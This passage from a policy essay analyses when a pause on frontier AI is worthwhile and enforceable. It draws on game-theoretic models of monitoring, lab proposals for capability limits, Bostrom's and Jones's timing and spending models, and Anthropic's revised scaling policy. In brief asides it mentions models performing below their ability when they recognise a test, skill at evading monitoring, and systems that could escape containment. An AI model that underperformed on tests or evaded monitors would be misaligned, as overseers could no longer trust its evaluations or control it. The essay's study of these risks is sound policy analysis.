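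Gan assigns each country invented payoffs to find when cheating becomes worthwhile. A mutual pause is worth 2.5, an open race 1, and getting ahead in secret 3.2. If a cheat is caught in time, the result is an open race. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2, which is less than 2.5 once p exceeds about 32 per cent. Inspectors therefore need a better than 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat before it catches up, but they don't need to catch every one. The less time a cheat needs, the faster inspectors must work, and faster inspection costs more.

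At the start, enough monitoring would cost each country about 0.86, less than the 1.5 it would gain by pausing instead of racing. By month 24, the monitoring would cost 1.8, so both countries would rather race than pay for it. At month 18.9, the cost equals the gain from pausing. The next table shows how much that date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which a pause can hold |
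|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would gain 60% of control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
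| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |

Gan plans for the pause to last 36 months, so in the last case, by month 31.8, a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before it ends.

Plan A calls for five years, but on these numbers it would fail unless monitoring became much cheaper or something else changed. One obvious change is to freeze the stock of chips as well as the models, because the response time shrinks only if the computing power available to a cheat keeps growing. William MacAskill suggests that countries agree to limit how many chips they build each year. This would make the response time shrink more slowly, but it would also give inspectors more to check.

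The date of 18.9 months is much less reliable than the mechanism behind it. It depends on the assumption that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it, even briefly. In Gan's scenario, however, a leader that ignored the cheating until the pause ended would still reach the final milestone first. The payoffs are also based on milder risks than the rest of the paper, with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race. At the scenario's 80 per cent, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than race, and the follower knows it. No amount of monitoring can then deter cheating until six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement can hold only between about months 6 and 10.

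If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75, the pause is worth less to both countries and collapses almost immediately at the standard monitoring cost. Together, these results suggest that a pause needs good monitoring in place from the first day, and that negotiators should expect its terms to tighten over time.

### The proposals of late 2026

In November 2026 the leading American laboratories began to discuss adopting shared limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how well the company's models predict text, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model. He suggested that laboratories use this measure, known as pretraining loss or perplexity, to set the limits. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,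 thanks OpenAI for publishing the data even though doing so disadvantaged the company. He also quotes a METR employee who considers the measure much better than computing power alone, since gains in efficiency seem to explain much of the recent acceleration.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, turned this into a broader proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly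 beyond their understanding.

Downes's short commentary, also titled *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a threshold that a company can't pass without evidence is a real constraint, much like the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. But the two principles don't specify where the threshold should be or who would judge the evidence. If each company judges its own safeguards, it will tend to move the limit whenever it becomes inconvenient.

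Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He offers to collaborate on shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but he thinks pretraining loss would make a poor limit by itself. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback.

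Some of Kaplan's numbers, as given in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), show that a model's loss doesn't always track its ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which should mean it is stronger, but it scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

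Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by changing a model's training so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. A limit on the first stage of training would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He would also track the abilities of finished models, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

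Kaplan's objections are convincing, though they come from a competitor, and the measures he prefers also have a weakness. A model that recognises a test may perform below its ability, whereas pretraining loss is harder for a model to distort. Several measures together would be harder to game than either company's preferred measure. Governments could start collecting them now, because reporting them doesn't slow development.

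Other proposals focus on building the means to halt development before anyone needs them. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, Anthropic has argued that laboratories and governments may need to agree in advance on mechanisms to slow or halt work when AI passes certain thresholds. Plan A proposes the same for countries, with six years between the agreement and the pause. That interval is sensible because inspectors could practise and make mistakes while little depended on their findings.

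### Would restraint hand the lead to rivals?

Winter and Bullock's objection that research would continue in authoritarian states also applies to keeping options open. If a democracy slows down and a rival overtakes it, the rival may decide how people use the most powerful systems, and the democracy will have fewer choices than if it had kept going.

Amir extends the objection to agreements, under which each government would have to slow down without knowing whether its rival had already broken its promise. Legal attempts to hold a rival back have not worked well either. Within a year of the United States restricting exports of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. Amir prefers rules that benefit a country whatever others do, such as requiring a person to authorise lethal force and keeping a crisis line open between major powers. Those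 rules seem worth having, but they would not slow the development of more capable AI.

Gan's results support part of the objection. A domestic rule that limits the monthly risk from the leader's models makes the leader safer but raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The rule slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives an unrestrained follower time to catch up with systems that are just as dangerous and less well studied.

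Other forms of restraint do better in the same model. If the leader pauses for a year at the start and uses the time for safety research, the worldwide risk falls from 80 to 29 per cent. If it devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to development and 25 per cent to safety throughout, the risk falls to 41 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish makes the world safe from the other's AI. If the follower's programme remains dangerous until it is complete, the year's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. A unilateral pause is therefore worth much less to a government that cannot expect its lead to protect it from foreign systems.

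A lead can still give a country time to pause, but only if the country is willing to give up some of that lead. Better security makes a longer pause possible. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the longest safe pause from 12 to about 15 months and cuts the risk with that pause from 29 to 18 per cent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for restrictions on chips, lengthens the pause by only about six weeks. Gan doesn't consider how hard either change would be to achieve, but the comparison suggests that protecting research secrets deserves at least as much attention as export controls.

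The objection is weakest when rivals accept the same limits. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals without trusting each other, and nearly every country joined the agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Amir thinks a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating. In Gan's game, suspicion alone does not end the agreement, because each side needs only a good enough chance of catching the other cheating. Whether this is true of an AI agreement depends on inspection methods that nobody has yet tested on a rival's data centres.

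### Stopping capability without restraint now

Most of the preparation for a later slowdown would not slow AI development today. Governments can keep a register of large data centres and require developers to report their internal models as well as their products. They can help companies protect weights and research secrets, fund research on inspection methods, and start talks with rivals. Legislatures can also pass a law in advance that gives the government power to halt development if a specific trigger is met. These measures mostly meet Winter and Bullock's own test of placing little burden on innovation, so there is good reason to include them in a programme meant to keep as many options open as possible.

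Some ways of keeping the ability to slow down or stop do involve restraint now. A government that wants to be able to withdraw a dangerous model later has to stop its developer from publishing the weights, though this is a narrow restraint. Keeping track of chips may mean refusing to sell them to buyers who will not accept inspection. Strict security can also slow research a little, because scientists share less and spend more time on precautions.

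The larger difficulty is that governments could keep all the inspectors and legal powers they had built and still lose the ability to stop, because an agreement would no longer last long enough to be useful. In Gan's model, if the follower acquires more chips and relies on copying for only 41 per cent of its initial progress instead of 81 per cent, the last point at which a pause can hold falls from month 18.9 to month 2.5, even though the follower is still six months behind.

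A government can therefore keep the ability to stop AI development without restraining it generally, but only for a limited time. Waiting becomes less attractive as that time runs out, just as it does in Pindyck's pollution example when delay makes the policy less effective. Officials who decide not to slow AI now should regularly estimate how much longer they could impose an effective pause, and decide in advance how short that time can get before they act.

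## What early action costs

An effective pause would also hold back whatever good AI would do in the meantime. The costs of early action go well beyond what companies spend to comply with rules, because they include opportunity costs, the value of what people give up by acting early. Restraint can delay medical advances. Preparation takes money and political effort that governments could have used elsewhere, and officials who plan for future AI have less time to address the harm that AI does today.

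### Benefits that arrive later

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that any assessment of a pause should count the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day. If superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, could cure diseases and reverse ageing, then each year of delay would mean the deaths of people who might otherwise have lived to benefit. Bostrom therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

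He takes a person-affecting view, which here means that he counts only the interests of people now alive. In his simplest model, they live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, their yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance x of failure, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if

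(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also lets people wait while research makes the launch safer, and finds that

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

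Here p is the chance of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once.

If the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year (r = 0.105), the best delay is 9.4 years. Waiting for the first year lowers the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. About 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, but they had only an even chance of surviving a launch, so their deaths lower the overall survival rate by about 1.25 points. As the danger shrinks, each further year removes less of it. Once it is down to 19 per cent, the deaths during another year of waiting offset the reduction in risk. Launching at that point gives people a life expectancy of about 910 years, compared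 with 700 if they launch immediately.

The next table applies the formula to other rates of safety progress, again starting from a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 700 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 1,059 years |
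| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 1,231 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1,330 years |

The best delay is longest when research reduces the danger at a moderate rate. If research is very slow, people die waiting for little improvement in safety, and if it is very fast, it soon removes most of the danger. Delays of several decades are best only when the danger is very high and research is slow. For example, if the chance of catastrophe starts at 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay is 31 years.

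In the basic model, an even chance of either doubling one's remaining life or dying at once is a fair bet, but few people would take it. Bostrom therefore also tries giving less weight to the later years of a very long life. This lengthens the best delays, though not drastically. Giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor generally shortens the delays, because those people have less to lose and less time to wait.

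### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to deploy, because they can then test that system and use its abilities in their research. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. On these assumptions, the best time for a pause, often of a few months or a few years, is after the system is built but before it is widely deployed. In many of his scenarios, developers should also build the system sooner than they otherwise would.

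This is nearly the opposite of Gan's result that a pause does the most good at the beginning. In Gan's model, every stronger system adds danger as soon as it runs, while in Bostrom's main model the danger comes with deployment. Bostrom's plan therefore suits a system that developers can contain during testing, but is much riskier for one that could escape or that a rival could steal.

The plan also requires that someone be able to stop at the last moment. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, so it could not pause alone for long. A government could make every company pause only if it had already built the means to do so, and moving fast leaves it less time to build them. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a rule of launching if the tests go well and waiting if they don't. He stresses that such tests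 are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may think it was pointless and refuse to pause later. An exemption for national security could push research into the military. Chips and better methods could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead to work on safety, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. These dangers are a much stronger objection to a broad moratorium than to a short delay to one system.

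### What the timing model leaves out

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation ignores what people actually want. He expects that most people would find the offer of a thousand-year life absurd if it came with a substantial risk of human extinction. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. He is also struck that Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to make philosophers care about future generations, has left them out. Bostrom openly defers them to future work, but Haggstrom still holds him responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first.

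Even a modest concern for future people would allow a much longer wait. If people in the 50 per cent example were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make later generations safer, they could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then fall from 19 to 6 per cent.

Some philosophers defend person-affecting views. The standard objection, the non-identity problem, is that such views seem to permit creating a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* notes that a growing number of philosophers accept this result and that others have devised versions that avoid it, then raises a new difficulty for both. Bostrom's results depend on how this dispute is resolved, and a government can recognize that without resolving it.

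The 97 per cent limit also faces a more direct objection. Bostrom notes that his chance of catastrophe can be read as the expected share of people a launch would kill. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years of life would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. It would therefore pass the test, although almost everyone would call it an atrocity. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

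A defender of the model can reply that killing people differs morally from allowing a dangerous technology, and that a massacre leaves the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. Those are good reasons to judge the two cases differently, but the model includes neither. The 97 per cent figure is therefore the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and it does not establish how much risk a government should accept.

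Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. If it raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the best delay in the 50 per cent example would grow from 9 to 15 years. Bostrom accepts that better medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile, but does not estimate how likely such progress is. It would be more likely under a restriction that exempted medical AI than under a general halt.

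Some restraint is justified even by Bostrom's test, which is whether it raises life expectancy. When the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a year's delay meets that test if it lowers the chance by about two percentage points. The year-long pause in Gan's main example lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If losing control of AI killed everyone, that pause would raise life expectancy in Bostrom's model from 350 years to about 1,160. The dispute is therefore largely about how much a delay would improve safety.

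### How much risk faster growth is worth

The case for taking a large risk is much weaker if AI makes people richer without extending their lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers a society that can adopt AI if it accepts a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking under different assumptions about AI's benefits.

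| How quickly extra consumption loses value (γ) | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When γ is 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the last, and welfare has an upper limit. Jones estimates that Americans already value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year, so people who are well off have a lot to lose and little to gain from more wealth. Extra years of life, unlike extra wealth, directly offset the years that people risk losing.

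In Jones's model, caring about future generations can make people accept more risk. If AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate, and society gives the distant future nearly as much weight as the present, the largest acceptable risk rises to about 91 per cent. This is because every later generation would also be larger and live longer.

Jones's model assumes that society has to adopt AI now or never. If it could wait for a safer version, later generations would get almost all the same benefits, and caring about them would be a strong reason to wait. Jones recognises that a delay may be best while research can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model and finds that economic growth from other sources also weakens the case for accepting a high risk from AI.

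Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 per cent of the population, because either gives each person a 10 per cent chance of dying. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risks in his table.

The objection that early action delays AI's benefits applies almost entirely to restraint, and most strongly to restraint that is broad or lengthy. Preparing for transformative AI and building the ability to halt its development cause little delay by themselves, although a government that can halt development may be tempted to do so too soon.

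### An almost unlimited budget

Preparation mainly takes public money and political effort. Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited amounts of both, because they think even a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would be worth a thousand times what was spent.

For that to be true, a success would have to be worth 20,000 times what the measure cost. A 5 per cent chance of "some positive impact" does not guarantee that a success would be worth that much. If a testing office costs $100 million and a success is worth $1 billion, the office returns $50 million on average, half its cost.

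A success might be worth far more. American agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million, as the same economist notes in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that rate, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Suppose a measure has a 5 per cent chance of success. The next table shows how much a success would have to lower the risk of AI killing everyone in the country for the measure to be worth its cost.

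| Cost of the measure | Reduction that repays the cost | Reduction that repays it a thousand times |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.00006 percentage points | 0.06 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 0.006 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.6 percentage points | Impossible |

Winter and Bullock's claim is plausible for a testing office that costs $100 million. For a $10 billion measure, the claim holds only if the measure is extraordinarily successful, and for a $1 trillion measure, the benefit would have to exceed the combined value of all American lives. Even the trillion-dollar measure could be worth its cost, so the figures support spending a lot, but the case for a measure still depends on its price.

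Even a measure that repays its cost is a poor choice if the money could do more good elsewhere. Suppose that spending $100 million on vaccinations would certainly save 200 lives, worth $2 billion at the same rate. With a 5 per cent chance of success, the testing office would be a better use of the money only if success were worth more than $40 billion. It might well be, but somebody has to make the comparison. AI measures also need to be compared with each other. If a reporting system has a 20 per cent chance of achieving the same result as the office at the same price, the government should fund the reporting system first.

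Jones makes a more careful case for high spending. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its economic output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over a decade. Spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, even if people care nothing for future generations.

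Whether to spend anything depends on a simple test. Spending is worthwhile only if

share of avoidable risk removed by a year's output × years × value of the lives at stake > 1

The last term is the value of the expected loss of life from the avoidable risk, measured in years of output. In the main example, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3 and it would be best to spend nothing.

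Jones ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions about the danger and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. One per cent of American output is about $290 billion, nearly 20,000 times the 2026 budget of the American testing institute CAISI. Governments could therefore raise their spending enormously before the difference between a lot of spending and almost unlimited spending mattered in practice.

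These results depend on guesses about how well the spending would work. In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari points to the huge uncertainty about the numbers but argues that a lack of data is no reason to abandon an important problem. He is right, though the uncertainty is a reason to increase spending in stages. A government that gave its testers $290 billion next year could not find enough competent people to hire, and would probably pay more for the same people.

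Political effort runs out sooner than money. A government can borrow to pay for a testing office, but a legislature can pass only so many difficult bills in a session. A minister who spends a year fighting for emergency powers over AI may have little influence left for anything else. This is a weak objection to measures that companies already accept, such as incident reporting. It is a much stronger objection to building the ability to halt AI development, which may require new legal powers and an agreement with a rival country. Restraining AI development also takes political effort, because governments have to defend the limits against everyone who would gain from faster progress.

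### Small chances of enormous benefits

Winter and Bullock use a 5 per cent chance in their calculation, though one of their premises is that nobody knows what transformative AI will bring. They could reply that the figure is only an illustration and that their argument doesn't depend on an exact probability. Suppose people agree only that the testing office's chance of success lies between 0.1 and 20 per cent. Even at 0.1 per cent, the office would be worth its $100 million if a success lowered the risk of everyone in the country dying by 0.003 percentage points. It would then be worth funding at every probability in that range, so the government wouldn't need to choose one.

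That reply works only if people know that the measure is more likely to help than to harm. Suppose that a measure has a 5 per cent chance of doing enormous good and a 4 per cent chance of doing equal harm, perhaps by giving a future government powers that it abuses. The possible harm cancels four-fifths of the expected benefit. If the chance of harm is 6 per cent, the expected benefit is negative, and larger stakes make it more negative. Winter and Bullock accept part of this point, because they limit their advice to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. But people can apply that limit only if they know at least which probability is larger. They plausibly know this for a testing office, but it is much less clear that they do for sweeping emergency powers.

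If the stakes can grow without limit, expected-value reasoning also leads to what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a great enough good is better than any modest good that is certain. In the 2013 paper on existential catastrophe, Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Haggstrom has written that he is extremely uneasy at the thought of politicians taking this kind of claim literally.

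In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley give a political reason for the same unease. If governments valued the far future as highly as some longtermists do, they would have to reduce existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and a democracy cannot act on that reasoning. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Winter and Bullock's call for almost unlimited spending goes too far in a similar way, although they base it on the size of the transition, not on future generations.

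One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small chances. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. But small chances add up. If each of 10,000 safety measures lowers the risk of disaster by one in a million, a government that follows Buffon's rule will reject each one, although together they would lower the risk by one percentage point. Another way is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be, as Jones does when γ is above 1. But near that limit, even a huge additional benefit counts for almost nothing.

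The case for a testing office does not depend on resolving this debate, because a 5 per cent chance is not tiny. People routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. The philosophical problem becomes serious only when each additional billion buys a smaller and more speculative chance of success, as would eventually happen with "almost unlimited" spending.

Winter and Bullock are more sceptical of enormous stakes when other people use them to argue for restricting AI. This looks inconsistent, but they have a reasonable defence, because restricting AI may give up benefits as enormous as the harm it prevents, whereas a testing budget gives up only the other things the money could have bought. The defence works for spending, but less well for emergency powers that could themselves do enormous harm.

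### Attention to harms already occurring

Officials who spend their time on future catastrophes may neglect the people AI is harming now. A fraudster can already use a cloned voice to empty someone's bank account, and a faulty program can deny a family its benefits. If an agency has ten AI experts and assigns eight to test whether AI could help someone make biological weapons, only two are left for everything else. More money would help only slowly, because experts are scarce.

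The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an alternative that takes both present and future harm seriously. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control, and rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They expect society to take decades to absorb the technology, and they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could do a lot of harm if AI turns out to be normal. They recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right.

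Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in the technology does. They favour many defences at once, of which aligning AI with human intentions is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They also call for serious reform of institutions and for better evidence, including on whether AI will start to improve itself.

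The invented example about preparation shows why resilience is attractive under deep uncertainty. Suppose the chance of danger is again 20 per cent and better defences reduce all the damage from dangerous AI by a quarter. A government that never learns whether AI is dangerous then has an expected loss of 15 instead of 20, whereas preparation would not have reduced its loss at all.

The same defences make preparation somewhat less valuable, because they leave less damage for a timely intervention to prevent. They reduce the value of the option from 16 to 12. That is still more than the 5 that preparation costs, so a government that can afford both should fund both the defences and the preparation.

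In practice, resilience and preparation overlap a good deal. Somebody had to repair the software vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found, whether or not the government restricted the model. Testers can warn a hospital that attacks are about to become easier, but the hospital is safer only once its staff have updated their systems. Both approaches require incident reports, technical experts in government and evidence from outside the companies, and both still work if the forecasts are wrong.

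Kapoor and colleagues differ from Winter and Bullock most over urgency. If society absorbs AI over decades, a government has time to learn from early harms and build institutions, so acting early matters less. Winter and Bullock fear a much faster transition. The argument from Kapoor and colleagues that adoption will be slow is strong for offices, hospitals and schools, which rarely reorganise in a year. It is weaker for cyberattacks or theft of model weights, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for the rest of society to adapt.

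How much preparation diverts attention from present harms depends on its design. An incident-reporting system that covers fraud and wrongful decisions as well as catastrophic risks gives officials practice every week, and it helps people even if transformative AI never arrives. One that covers only catastrophes may receive so few reports that its staff learn very little. The diversion is harder to avoid when a government builds the ability to halt AI development. Counting chips and negotiating a treaty do almost nothing for the victims of a voice-cloning scam, so a government with few experts has to decide how many to assign to that work.

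## Whether the option would be used well

Money and experts can give a government the ability to respond to dangerous AI, but that ability is worth having only if somebody uses it at the right time and for good reasons. Economists who calculate option value usually assume that this will happen. Fisher's planner, for example, is assumed to keep the forest once she learns that it is valuable, though a real planner might hesitate or clear it to please a friend.

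Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, studied how the assumption fails in business. They argue that companies often wrongly describe a series of small investments as an option. Investing in stages limits a company's losses only if the company drops projects that go badly. Tewari sums up their test for a real option as a credible right to act, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision later.

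### Why options go unused

Someone who holds an option on a share can look up the share's price, cannot influence it, and has to decide by a fixed date. None of this is true for managers developing a new technology. If a trial fails, they learn only that the technology failed with that budget, timeframe and market, so somebody can always propose another attempt. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure". Results also come in gradually, so a company is unlikely to decide whether to continue a research project soon after starting it.

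People inside a company also want different things. An executive with twenty projects can easily give one up, but the careers of the managers who run it may depend on its survival. At one high-technology company, staff spoke of a "death row" of projects that the company had formally marked for termination but repeatedly spared.

Governments would have much the same problem with AI. After a bad test result, the developer might still be able to make the model safe with another month's work, and after a year of ambiguous evidence, the next year's might be clearer. There is no expiry date to force a choice, and the head of a testing office will usually find it safer to ask for more tests than to recommend stopping a popular product.

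Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to give up some flexibility by setting deadlines, milestones and criteria for stopping before a project begins. But a company that sticks to its criteria will abandon some failed projects that had turned up something useful. In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue that this loss is a strategic trade-off that good management cannot remove, in reply to critics who treated it as a simple problem of implementation. Similarly, a government that commits to firm criteria for intervening will sometimes restrict a harmless system.

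### What mistakes do to the option's value

In the main example, the option to intervene is worth 16 because the government always acts when AI is dangerous and never when it is benign. Real governments would make both kinds of mistake. Intervening saves 80 if AI is dangerous and loses 30 if it is benign. With a 20 per cent chance of danger, the option is therefore worth

0.2 × 80 × h − 0.8 × 30 × f = 16h − 24f

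where h is the share of dangerous cases in which the government acts and f is the share of benign cases in which it does.

| Acts in dangerous cases | Acts in benign cases | Worth of the option | Net of the 5 spent on preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 16 | 11 |
| 70% | 10% | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 30% | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 20% | 1.6 | −3.4 |
| 40% | 30% | −0.8 | −5.8 |

The value in the last row is negative because the government intervenes so badly that it would be better off without the power, even if it gave up nothing to get it. The rule that option value can never be negative assumes that the decision-maker chooses well.

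Being more willing to act doesn't necessarily make the option more valuable either. The option is worth less to a government that acts in 90 per cent of dangerous cases and 30 per cent of benign ones than to one that acts in 70 and 10 per cent, even though the first government responds to more of the dangerous cases. Benign AI is four times as likely as dangerous AI in this example, so false alarms add up quickly.

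The option's value depends on the size of the possible losses and the chance of danger. If the losses from dangerous AI were ten times as large, even the government that acts in 40 per cent of dangerous cases and 20 per cent of benign ones would have an option worth about 59. With the original losses but only a 5 per cent chance of danger, the government with rates of 70 and 10 per cent would gain nothing from its option. The more likely or severe people expect a catastrophe to be, the more reason they have to worry about hesitation rather than needless intervention.

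Better information can help a government act in dangerous cases and hold back in benign ones, whereas stronger powers tend to make it act more often in both. This is a good reason to build up testing and reporting before adding powers, as long as the powers arrive in time.

### Acting too late

Even officials who know that AI is dangerous can wait too long to intervene if the harm comes in small steps. Suppose AI would cause a total loss of 100 in ten steps of 10, and intervening at any point would lose 20 but prevent all the remaining harm. Officials who compare only the next loss of 10 with the 20 will put off intervening every time. After eight steps, intervening gains nothing, because only 20 of the harm is left to prevent. Society loses 100, although intervening at the start would have limited the loss to 20.

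More often, people will disagree about whether there is a danger. The best evidence of what happens then comes from Anthropic, which adopted a conditional rule for itself, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy linked levels of AI capability to required safeguards, and implied that Anthropic would pause development or release if it could not have them ready. The company also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, other companies and governments would see the evidence and act.

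In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

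The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the need for safeguards that no company could provide alone. One such safeguard is security against the most capable state attackers, which is "currently not possible" according to a RAND report.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or strong evidence that every competitor close to such a model has good safeguards. But it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met, so outsiders should not expect these promises to produce a pause.

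In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, identify another weakness of the old policy. Crossing a threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, partly because an escape clause let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, but they fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will now weaken theirs.

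Some outsiders exaggerated when they went further and concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless, a view Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy led Anthropic to develop much stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, in place since May 2025. Anthropic kept the commitments it could manage and withdrew the one that might have halted its work, before it had to act on it.

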